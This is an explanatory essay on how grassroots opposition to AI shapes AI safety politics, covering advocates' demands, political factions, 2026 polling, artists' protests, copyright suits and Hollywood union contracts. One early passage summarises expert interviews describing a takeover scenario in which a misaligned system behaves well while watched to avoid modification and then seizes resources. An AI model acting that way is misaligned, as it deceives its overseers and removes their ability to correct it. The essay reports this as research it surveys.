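# How Grassroots Hostility Toward AI Shapes the Politics of AI Safety

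## Who opposes AI, and what AI safety advocates want

People oppose artificial intelligence (AI) for quite different reasons. Some fear that future systems will escape human control or help someone kill on a mass scale. Many more dislike what AI already does or who owns it. They include illustrators whose pictures were used to train image generators, parents uneasy about chatbots, and homeowners next to a proposed data center (a warehouse of computers that run AI models). People who want to prevent a catastrophe need governments to act, and governments pay attention to voters. The wider dislike of AI could therefore give these advocates political power, but it can also harm their cause.

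### What AI safety advocates fear and ask for

AI safety is the research and advocacy that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, above all loss of human control and mass-casualty misuse. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe a broader conception that includes any project that tries to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and argue that people in the field often think and talk in ways that do not fit it. Under the broader conception, a campaigner against biased hiring software works in AI safety, though in ordinary political use that work belongs to AI ethics, the research and advocacy tradition concerned with present harms such as bias, surveillance and exploited labor.

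Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends humanity's control of its future. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety specialists between March 2023 and February 2024 about how this might happen. They most often described roughly the following scenario. A company builds a very capable system that can pursue long-term goals, but its goals differ somewhat from the ones its operators intended. The system behaves well while they are watching, since they would otherwise modify it. Eventually it takes control of money, computers and people, because such control is useful for almost any goal.

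Seven of the 17 interviewees accepted this story to some degree and two rejected it. Some worried more about slower damage, such as extreme inequality, failing institutions, or people gradually losing their say over how society runs. One thought the misuse of freely downloadable models was the bigger threat. Everyone McLean approached already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, so the interviews reveal more about disagreements inside the field than about what AI experts in general believe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed a wider group of 111 experts, 78% of whom agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though someone can agree with this and still think catastrophe unlikely.

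Advocates' demands vary considerably in strength. Adam Gleave, whom McLean interviewed, wanted more testing, independent audits, and a rule against deploying a system before it meets safety criteria. Advocates who worked within European regulatory bodies championed disclosure and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The European Union's AI Act includes both, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* In the United States, the campaign network Public First, which has received money from the AI company Anthropic, wants binding rules for frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models.

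Others want development to stop. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter that asked AI companies for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) goes further and seeks an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Until governments are willing, it would settle for an "off switch", the legal and technical capacity to impose a halt later. Many people in AI safety think it is a mistake to ask for a pause. Three of McLean's interviewees held that view, and only one supported pause advocacy. Nora Belrose, who opposed it, argued that researchers would have only weak models to test their ideas on, that progress would jump once the pause ended, and that work would move to places with looser rules.

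### Why the field preferred to persuade experts

For years most advocates played what activists call the inside game. They took jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks, and tried to convince the people around them. They did this partly because they saw the danger as an unsolved technical problem, which public petitions would do little to solve. MIRI, for example, spent most of its time on alignment, the technical work of making an AI system's goals match its makers' intentions, and on outreach to people who might join it.

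McLean's interviewees gave less flattering explanations. Three said that the field had underestimated what public support and policy could do. Jamie Bernardi attributed this to rationalists' mistrust of governments and dislike of consensus views. Much of the early worry about AI took shape among rationalists, an online community devoted to clear reasoning. Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of the protest group PauseAI, suspected that people had convinced themselves that the work they enjoyed was also what would save the world.

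Advocates also feared that publicity would start a race. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* finds some support for this fear in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which spread the warning about AI but also helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI. Private contacts among elites fed the race too. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* describes a party in 2010 at which Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and the best-known person warning of extinction from AI, introduced the founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel, who gave them their first major investment within weeks. If anything, these episodes suggest being careful about exciting rich and capable people, which is different from talking to voters.

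The AI safety field has had little need for paying members or sympathetic newspapers because it has its own forums and a very large donor. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, sent talent and funds into the field. Its largest funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has directed more than $530 million to AI risk since 2016, by Justen's account. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) traces how the community spread its ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. People in the field also hear fewer objections. Eight of McLean's 17 interviewees called the field too insular, and outside critics reviewed in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) blamed its ties to effective altruism and rationalism for shutting out other voices.

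The approach did produce results. Transformer lists President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which included transparency requirements; the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government; and parts of the EU's AI Act. It also notes that these results were fragile, since President Trump rescinded the order and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law.

In 2023, MIRI decided to put policy and public communication ahead of research. The abilities of the newest models had alarmed its staff, and ordinary readers had responded more sensibly to warnings of extinction than the staff expected. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* that March was the magazine's most visited page for a week. People in the field still disagree about whether to build a mass movement.

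### What other opponents object to

Most complaints about AI have nothing to do with superintelligence. Workers fear for their jobs. Actors' and writers' unions are fighting over consent and payment for the material companies use to train models. Readers and viewers complain about "slop", the low-quality text, images and video that AI produces in bulk. Parents and religious conservatives worry about what chatbots do to children and families. People who live near data centers object to the buildings and to higher electricity bills.

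Some of these complaints cross party lines. Opposition to surveillance has long united progressives and libertarians, and Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has begun looking for common ground with libertarian lawmakers on AI. Concentrated wealth is another shared complaint. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes right-wing populists as fearing the rebuilding of the economy around Big Tech and the power of "a tiny and unaccountable elite". Many on the left would say much the same. But the remedies these critics want differ from those of safety advocates. Some of the same conservatives want to limit minors' access to chatbots, which would not stop anyone from training a dangerous system.

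AI ethics is the camp closest to AI safety in subject and, in some respects, the most hostile to it. It took shape in the mid-2010s, partly out of research that showed racial bias in facial recognition and prison-sentencing tools. Its researchers tend to ask whose interests a system serves, while safety researchers ask whether anyone can control it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83% of co-authorship ties stayed within one camp. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. But about half of the researchers with two or more papers had written work that matched keywords from both fields. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount that when the pause letter appeared in 2023, some of the most deeply felt criticism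 came from ethics researchers, who thought it gave speculative risks attention that existing harms deserved.

### Six factions

Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a field guide from the Higher Ground Institute, sorts the organized players in US politics into six groups:

- The Tech Right believes that AI will bring abundance and that regulation protects incumbents and helps China. Its donors, among them the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, want preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on AI.
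- The AI Safety faction believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules with support from both parties. Much of its campaign money comes from Anthropic, which builds frontier models itself.
- The AI Ethics faction concentrates on bias and discrimination. It has influence but spends nothing on elections.
- AI Populists hold that the trouble lies in who controls AI, and they want Democrats to stand up to the industry. Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors pay for their campaigns.
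- MAGA Populists are the part of President Trump's base that distrusts Big Tech, with the broadcaster Steve Bannon as its loudest voice. Jobs, children and traditional family life are their main concerns.
- Pragmatists work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

This grouping is one organization's, and others divide the camps differently. Justen, who works for a journalism center that Coefficient Giving funds, does not treat AI Populists as a separate faction and thinks the ethics camp has merged into a broad left-wing coalition against AI. Membership is also disputed. The advocacy group Humans First says it represents the MAGA base, but people close to the administration told Axios that it has no influence in the White House. AI populism is also an outlook, the view that a wealthy elite is imposing AI on an unwilling public. This outlook extends beyond the two populist factions,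 and many people who hold it belong to no organization.

### Turning points, 2022 to 2026

Justen and Transformer between them record most of the events up to the end of 2025.

- Late 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its pause letter.
- May 2023: Hollywood writers go on strike, partly over AI. The heads of the leading AI companies sign a statement that ranks extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
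- October 2023: Biden signs his executive order on AI.
- 2024: The EU passes its AI Act.
- July 2025: The US Senate votes 99–1 against a state-law moratorium, a proposed federal ban on states enforcing their own AI laws.
- August 2025: Investors and AI executives launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.
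- December 2025: Trump signs an order that directs his administration to sue states over their AI laws.
- April 2026: An attacker throws a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.
- November 2026: Democrats gain more than 40 House seats in the midterm elections, and voters go against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by Gage's count.

### How hostility can affect the politics of safety

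Anti-AI hostility can help or hinder safety advocates in four ways: through alliance, conflation, backlash and pressure on legislators.

The most visible connection between AI's opponents and safety advocates is alliance, since people can support the same measure for different reasons. Bannon, the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren all opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. NonZero Newsletter reported that Bannon also signed a safety appeal alongside the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

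Conflation means treating separate technologies, harms or demands as one because they are all called AI. The word "safety" is an example. In an earlier edition of the guide *AI Factions*, Gage notes that it can refer to extinction, discrimination or the protection of children, and that the Tech Right takes it to mean a plan by big companies to write their own rules. A politician who promises AI safety can therefore consider the promise kept after passing an age limit for chatbots. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whom Transformer interviewed, fears that a popular movement would lose existential risk among its other causes in this way.

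Safety advocates also face backlash. Many have worked for AI companies or taken money from people who invested in them, so anger at the industry can easily extend to them. A former Biden official told Politico that people on the left in Washington "think EAs [effective altruists] are the devil". Violence also exposes advocates to criticism from their opponents in the industry. The man police arrested for the attack on Altman's home had written about existential risk and posted in PauseAI's online chat. PauseAI condemned the attack, but critics can still hold the whole field responsible for it.

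Pressure on legislators depends on salience, which is how much an issue influences people's votes and actions, as distinct from what they think about it. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, argued in March that Trump's order against state laws had established the opposing sides for the coming campaign. It is hard to establish whether anger about AI then changed many votes. Every candidate the AI Populist groups opposed in the general election lost, but most were Republicans in a strong Democratic year, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing.

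## How many people dislike AI, and what they object to

In an NBC News (2026) poll of 1,000 registered U.S. voters, conducted between February 27 and March 3, 2026, 46% had negative feelings about AI, 26% had positive feelings and 27% were neutral. Of the other people, groups and places that voters rated, only the Democratic Party and Iran scored worse (Smith, *Majority of voters say risks of AI outweigh the benefits*, 2026).

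AI ranked below even ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, on net score (the positive share minus the negative share), with −20 to ICE's −18. Transformer repeated this ranking. But more voters disliked ICE (56%) than AI, and 47% rated ICE "very negative", compared with 22% for AI. AI's net score was so low partly because few voters viewed it positively.

### How the numbers change with the question

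Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In the latest results, from June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally (Pew Research Center, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). For *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), Pew asked what AI would do to society over the next 20 years. In an October poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026).

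Negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys that Roser (2026) compared in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. Roser left out surveys that relied on volunteers who sign up online, which can give misleading results. One poll of such volunteers found that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a random sample, the figure was 3%.

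| Survey | Dates (2026) | Sample | Question | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | Feb 17–23 | 5,119 adults | Effect on society over 20 years | 40% | 16% |
| NBC News | Feb 27–Mar 3 | 1,000 registered voters | Feelings toward AI | 46% | 26% |
| Quinnipiac | Mar 19–23 | 1,397 adults | More harm or more good | 55% | 34% |
| Pew Research Center | Jun 22–28 | 3,488 adults | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% |
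| ABC News | Oct 9–13 | 2,545 adults | Good or bad for society | 57% | 42% |

The positive share varies far more than the negative share, mostly because many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. People can therefore cite Pew's 9% to argue that hardly anybody likes AI, or the 42% to argue that the country is divided.

Whether opinion is getting worse also depends on the question. In Pew's series, concern jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, and differences that small could be sampling error, since the latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026). Worry about particular harms has risen more recently. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points since the previous April, according to Bloomberg's *More Than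 Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Pew found that 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64% in 2024. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reported that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. In February, 63% told Pew this. In October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported a similar share from a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, in which only 8% thought AI was moving too slowly. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a lower figure in September, about half of voters.

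### Which harms people fear most

The October ABC poll asked which dangers were a "high risk" as AI grows:

- AI hacking secure computer systems: 73%
- The loss of many jobs: 65%
- People losing the ability to make decisions without AI: 62%
- Greater economic inequality: 54%
- Human extinction: 33%

This agrees with a 2025 Seismic poll, cited by Transformer, in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns in every demographic group. Still, a third of Americans see a high risk of extinction, about as many as see a big chance that AI will make everyday tasks easier (34%).

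When pollsters ask about extinction by itself, the numbers are much higher. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser infers from this that most Americans believe there is such a risk. He is probably right, but people can be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen and still think it very unlikely. The ABC question is more useful for comparing fears because people applied the same scale to each danger.

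The wording of the danger may also affect how many people agree with safety advocates. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, roughly as many as said so about protecting workers. Safety advocates fear loss of control most, so they may find more agreement by talking about control than about extinction. But respondents could have understood human control in many ways, from preventing a rogue superintelligence to letting a person overrule an automated insurance decision. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

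Every ranking also depends on which harms the pollster lists. In the Fox News poll that Balara reported in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (2026), privacy had the worst result, with 63% of voters saying AI hurts it and 13% saying AI helps. The figures for job creation were 56% and 21%. Few AI safety advocates work on AI's effects on creative thinking or personal relationships, but an earlier Pew Research Center report (2025) found that far more people expected AI to damage these than to improve them.

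### Who dislikes AI most

Young adults used to be the least worried age group. In 2021, 31% of Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited, compared with 43% of those 65 and over. By June 2026 the share among those under 30 had risen to 55%, which Pew described as on par with the oldest group. On other questions the young are now the most negative. In the ABC poll, 65% of those under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and over. Older people object more to the speed of development. In Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 79% of those 65 and over considered it too fast, while a third of younger adults thought the pace was about right.

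Women are more than twice as concerned about AI as men, according to the Seismic poll. Particle News reports that in the NBC survey, women under 50 and voters under 35 were the most negative groups, while men over 50 and high-income voters were slightly positive. Tech Newsday reports that 56% of people in households earning less than $50,000 worried about AI displacing jobs, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes.

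Democrats have only recently become more worried about AI than Republicans. Republicans were the more worried party from 2021 until the two drew level in June 2025, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). A year later the figures were 49% and 56%, so the gap opened because Democrats grew more worried. The gap can be wider on other questions. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A likely reason for the gap is that Republicans now hold the White House and President Trump favors rapid development, though these polls can't establish that.

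The parties are still closer on AI than on most subjects. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, called the lack of polarization in its summer 2026 survey "particularly striking". Neither party has won the public's trust on the issue. In the NBC poll, 20% of voters said Republicans would deal with AI better, 19% said Democrats, and 33% said neither would do a good job. The parties agree more on some harms than on others. Majorities in both see a high risk to jobs, but 66% of Democrats and only 36% of Republicans see a high risk of greater inequality, and 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans see a high risk of extinction.

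### Experts and other countries

AI experts are much more enthusiastic about AI than the public is. The Pew Research Center (2025) asked both groups the same questions for a report published in April. According to the blog post *Artificial Debates*, 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of the public, and 76% expected to benefit personally, compared with 24%. The Next Web (2026) reports that 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. People who work on AI have good reason to expect it to benefit them, so this gap alone does not show that the public is misinformed.

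Pew also surveyed 24 other countries and found less concern in many of them than in the United States, as Faverio and Kikuchi noted in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (2026). A Gallup study that Gault described in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026) found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". Rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways, including how many people do office work that AI might take over, so the pattern doesn't show that using AI makes people afraid of it.

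Britain fits the pattern. *Artificial Debates* cites a representative survey of nearly 3,000 adults there, in which 69% were concerned about AI and 19% were excited. The British aren't necessarily more pessimistic than Americans, because only 12% of them gave neither answer, whereas 37% of Americans chose Pew's middle option.

### Why almost everyone supports regulation

In the September Quinnipiac poll, 91% of Americans thought it was important to establish "guardrails" for AI, and 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Numbers like these, which advocates like to quote, overstate how much people agree. A question about guardrails doesn't specify a rule, so respondents can each imagine the one they want. A parent who wants age checks on chatbots and a campaigner who wants to halt superintelligence would both answer yes.

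People agree less when the choices are more specific. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and only 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

Mentioning a rival country also seems to matter. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which was riskier, letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might allow a country like China to take the lead. Forty-three percent chose limited regulation, 33% chose strict rules and 23% were unsure. This was an online poll with a different question, so the fall from 86% to 43% doesn't measure the effect of mentioning China. To measure that, a pollster would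 have to ask two random halves of one sample the same question, with and without the rival. Still, the pro-regulation side led by only ten points when voters had to consider the risk of losing the lead to a country like China, which is the risk that opponents of regulation talk about most.

Many people also doubt that regulation will work. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Voters who want strict rules can therefore still be suspicious of any particular bill.

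### Many people are worried, but few vote on it

An opinion can have breadth, meaning that many people hold it, but little salience, meaning that it changes few votes. Suppose a district has 1,000 voters and 570 of them think the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, the same share as in the NBC poll. If one in 50 of those people would abandon a candidate over AI, a candidate who ignores them loses about 11 votes. Suppose also that 200 voters are angry about a hospital closing, and half of them would change their vote over it. A candidate who ignores them loses 100 votes, about nine times as many, from a group about a third the size. If opinions about AI stay the same but the share of worried voters who would vote on it rises to one in ten, the candidate who ignores them loses 57 votes instead of 11.

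The polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 people through online panels in January 2026. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues by importance, but no issue had risen more over the previous year. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported, based on the firm's polling, that AI mattered more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion.

Politicians and pollsters were slow to treat AI as a major issue. When NBC asked voters to choose the most important issue facing the country, AI was not among the nine choices, and only 1% named an issue that wasn't on the list. That spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Of those staff, 93% named inflation and the cost of living, and 6% named AI or data centers.

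AI's importance to voters rose sharply in September 2026, but it still ranked below traditional issues before the election. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities in late October. In an AP-NORC survey cited in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

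### Is the hostility confined to a loud minority?

More people use AI every year. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew had changed the question slightly. About a quarter used them daily. This growth might suggest that most people are content with AI and that only a loud minority complains.

But many AI users are critics too. In the NBC poll, 56% of voters had used an AI tool in the past two or three months, and 57% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. These figures add up to 113%, so at least 13% of voters belong to both groups, and the overlap is probably much larger. Young adults are the clearest example. Most of them use chatbots, yet they are the age group most likely to expect AI to harm society. They are also as likely to say that chatbots hurt their creativity as help it.

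People can find AI useful themselves and still think it is bad for the country. In the ABC poll, half of Americans called it good for them personally, while 57% called it bad for society. An individual also doesn't gain much by abstaining. An illustrator who refuses to use an image generator will still lose commissions to people who do. Some use is also hardly voluntary. Among employed adults, 38% use chatbots for work, and 60% of all adults read the AI summaries that search engines now put above their results.

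People can also dislike AI without much experience of it. In the British survey, 83% of the group labelled Disengaged Traditionalists were concerned about AI, although only 31% had ever used it.

The loud-minority view is partly right, because strong feelings account for most of the imbalance in opinion. In the NBC poll, 22% of voters felt very negative about AI and 5% very positive, while milder feelings were almost evenly split, at 24% negative and 21% positive. The ABC poll shows the same pattern, with 17% calling AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good, while the milder "bad" and "good" answers came to 40% each. About a fifth of American voters strongly dislike AI, and they outnumber its strong admirers by more than four to one.

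## How artists, writers and journalists came to oppose AI

Illustrators were organizing against AI years before a fifth of American voters felt very negative about it. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney became popular during 2022. Their makers had trained them on huge collections of pictures from the web, including working artists' portfolios, without asking or paying the pictures' creators. Anyone could type a description, sometimes with a living illustrator's name in it, and get a usable picture in seconds.

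### The ArtStation protest

The best-known early protest took place on ArtStation, where game, film and anime artists show their work to employers. On December 5, 2022, the Bulgarian artist Alexander Nanitchkov complained on Twitter that companies had "soullessly stolen" the work of artists and photographers, as Edwards reported in *Artists stage mass protest against AI-generated artwork on ArtStation*. AI images had begun to appear on ArtStation's homepage, and the following week users filled the site with Nanitchkov's picture of a crossed-out "AI". According to Edwards, they wanted to criticize the AI images on the site, and perhaps also to spoil any future model trained on its contents.

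Most of these artists weren't yet against AI in general. According to PC Gamer's *World's biggest art portfolio site embroiled in user protest against AI art*, artists were angrier about the sudden flood of AI pictures into places they used for work than about the idea of AI art or even its commercial use.

ArtStation then made the quarrel worse. Its moderators removed protest images, and users posted new ones with the words "Round Two, You're Not Listening", according to Artnet News's *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators*. The site published a policy in which it declined to become a "gatekeeper" that held back AI research and commerce. It offered a "NoAI" tag for artists who didn't want companies to train on their work, but artists had to tag their pictures one at a time, and any untagged picture remained open to training. Some users deleted their accounts.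 DeviantArt, an older art-sharing site, had a similar dispute with its members.

The tag left artists to do all the work of refusing. Someone with 400 pictures online had to tag each one, and pictures by artists who had stopped visiting the site stayed untagged. The protesters wanted the opposite default, with companies barred from using a picture until its maker agreed. Other professions had reason to want the same. The concept artist Karla Ortiz had already pointed out that photographers, actors and cinematographers faced this problem too.

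### The lawsuits

ArtStation had said that copyright law would govern the pictures artists left untagged, and artists soon tested that law in court. In January 2023 Ortiz, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the illustrator Kelly McKernan sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, and they later added Runway, another maker of image generators. It was the first copyright class action against image-generation companies, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). In September 2026 the judge moved the next major hearing to September 29, 2027, at the artists' request, and he has set no trial date.

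Many others have sued since. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that tracks the cases, counted 139 US copyright suits against AI companies by the end of August 2026. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new ones that month.

Most of these cases depend on fair use, the American rule that lets people copy protected work without permission for some purposes. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. AI companies focus on the purpose, arguing that training is "transformative" because the software extracts patterns from the works and does not offer the works themselves to readers. Creators emphasize the effect on the market, since an illustrator may lose commissions to a program that learned from her pictures.

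Judges have split over whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its chatbot, Claude, on copyrighted books, but had wrongly acquired millions of them from pirate websites. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. The authors' lawyer called it the largest known copyright recovery. *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that authors or publishers had claimed 91% of the books by the time another judge gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement compensated them for the piracy. By Alsup's reasoning, a company that bought a copy of each book and trained on it would owe the author nothing more.

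Days after Alsup ruled, Judge Vince Chhabria took nearly the opposite view of training but still found for the company, Meta. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarizes Chhabria's position as being that such training is usually not fair use, but that Meta won because the writers' lawyers had done a poor job. Chhabria thought a flood of machine-written books could ruin the market for human ones even if none of them copied a single passage, a harm lawyers call market dilution. If higher courts accept this theory, creators will be able to sue over what many of them resent most, having to compete with a machine that learned from their work.

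The first appeals court to consider AI training and fair use sided with the rights-holder. On September 29, 2026, it ruled that the startup ROSS Intelligence had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright by using its summaries of legal points to build a search tool for lawyers, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The judges said that the case was not about generative AI. But the writers' group Authors Alliance criticized the ruling in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), arguing that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

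The most closely watched case is the one The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the news publishers now suing together assert rights in 10.8 million works, and that at the start of November 2026 they were awaiting a ruling that could decide the case without a trial. The Trump administration sided with OpenAI in September, according to AFP's *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026). Library associations, the American Council of the Blind, a composer and a comedian also sided with OpenAI. The Copyright Alliance (2026) supported the publishers, arguing that companies already pay for training material, so taking it for free damages a real market.

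Large rights-holders have been willing to do business with AI companies even while suing them. Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal were still fighting Midjourney in court in August 2026. But PYMNTS reported that Disney had agreed in December 2025 to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and let its video generator use Disney characters, and that Warner Music had dropped its suits against two AI music startups and planned joint products with them. Disney objects to unpaid use of its characters, so illustrators who want image generators to disappear can't count on it as a long-term ally.

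### What the strikes won

Unlike the illustrators, Hollywood's unions had contracts to renegotiate and could strike for better terms. The Writers Guild of America went on strike on May 2, 2023, and reached a tentative agreement on September 24, according to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. Streaming pay and AI were both central issues. The Guild had asked studios not to use AI to write or rewrite scripts, and not to train it on members' work. The studios first responded by offering annual meetings to discuss technology.

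The final terms allow studios to use AI but protect writers' pay and credit. Software does not count as a writer, nor its output as "literary material". WGA's *Know Your Rights* explains that if a studio hires someone to fix a screenplay drafted by a chatbot, it must treat that person as the script's first writer and can't pay them the lower fee for a rewrite. Studios must disclose any AI-generated material they give to a writer. They can't require a writer to use AI, though a writer may choose to if the studio consents, according to LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*. The two sides did not settle whether studios may train AI on scripts, and the Guild reserved the right to argue that they may not.

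Actors struck from July to November 2023. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, wanted control over copies of members' faces and voices. It accused the studios of planning to scan background actors for one day's pay and reuse the scans indefinitely, which the studios denied. The contract that ended the strike required studios to get an actor's consent, and pay the actor, to make and use a digital replica of them. It gave weaker protection against wholly invented digital characters, for which a studio mainly had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

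In September 2025, the company Particle6 presented a synthetic actress named Tilly Norwood at the Zurich Film Festival and said that talent agencies were interested in representing her. SAG-AFTRA replied that Norwood was "not an actor" but the product of a program trained on the work of real performers, as Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) recount in *Dream Machine*. In June 2026, actors ratified a new contract that, according to their leaders, protects them against synthetic performers. More than 90% of voters approved it, but only about 19% of eligible members voted, Dalton (2026) reported in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*. Writers had approved their own contract in April. Neither union went on strike this time, and both contracts run for four years instead of the usual three, which is a long time for rules about a technology that changes this quickly.

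These contracts bind studios and streaming services. OpenAI and Midjourney never signed them, so writers and actors can't use them to stop an AI company from training on films and scripts. That gives the unions a reason to lobby lawmakers as well. The Writers Guild of America East (WGAE) lobbies against what WGAE's *Artificial Intelligence* calls the "theft and exploitation" of writers' work by AI models. SAG-AFTRA supported Tennessee's voice-protection law and SB 1047, a California bill about catastrophic risks.

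### Consent, credit and compensation

Campaigners often sum up what creators want as consent, credit and compensation. Consent means a company asks before it trains on someone's work or copies a performer's voice. Credit means it names the people whose work it used, or at least doesn't credit a machine instead, and compensation means it pays them. According to Woodbridge and O'Hare, 88% of respondents who used the online portal for a British government consultation on copyright wanted AI companies to license work in every case, and 3% backed the opt-out system ministers preferred. People with strong views are the most likely to answer a consultation, so these figures probably overstate how united creators are.

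Many creators also use AI. Woodbridge and O'Hare cite an Adobe survey of 16,000 creators in eight countries, 86% of whom used generative AI. Adobe sells AI tools and the figure may be too high, but many people evidently want to be paid for their own work while using software trained on other people's.

Creators object to how AI companies get their training material and who profits from it, while safety advocates worry about what the finished system can do. A company could license every book and picture it trains on, pay everyone generously, and still build a system that deceives its operators or helps someone make a weapon. Another company could train a harmless poetry program entirely on stolen poems.

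There is some overlap in practice. A company that has to disclose its training data has to keep records, which outside auditors could also use. Licensing makes training more expensive, which might slow some developers. It would slow small ones most, though, and Anthropic could pay $1.5 billion and carry on. Consent could be a stronger restraint than payment, because some artists would refuse at any price. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists who reject generative AI, takes its title from one of its interviewees. If everyone could refuse, companies would have to do without a great deal of material, but they might still build a dangerous system from computer code, scientific papers and text written by other models.

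### How online communities enforce refusal

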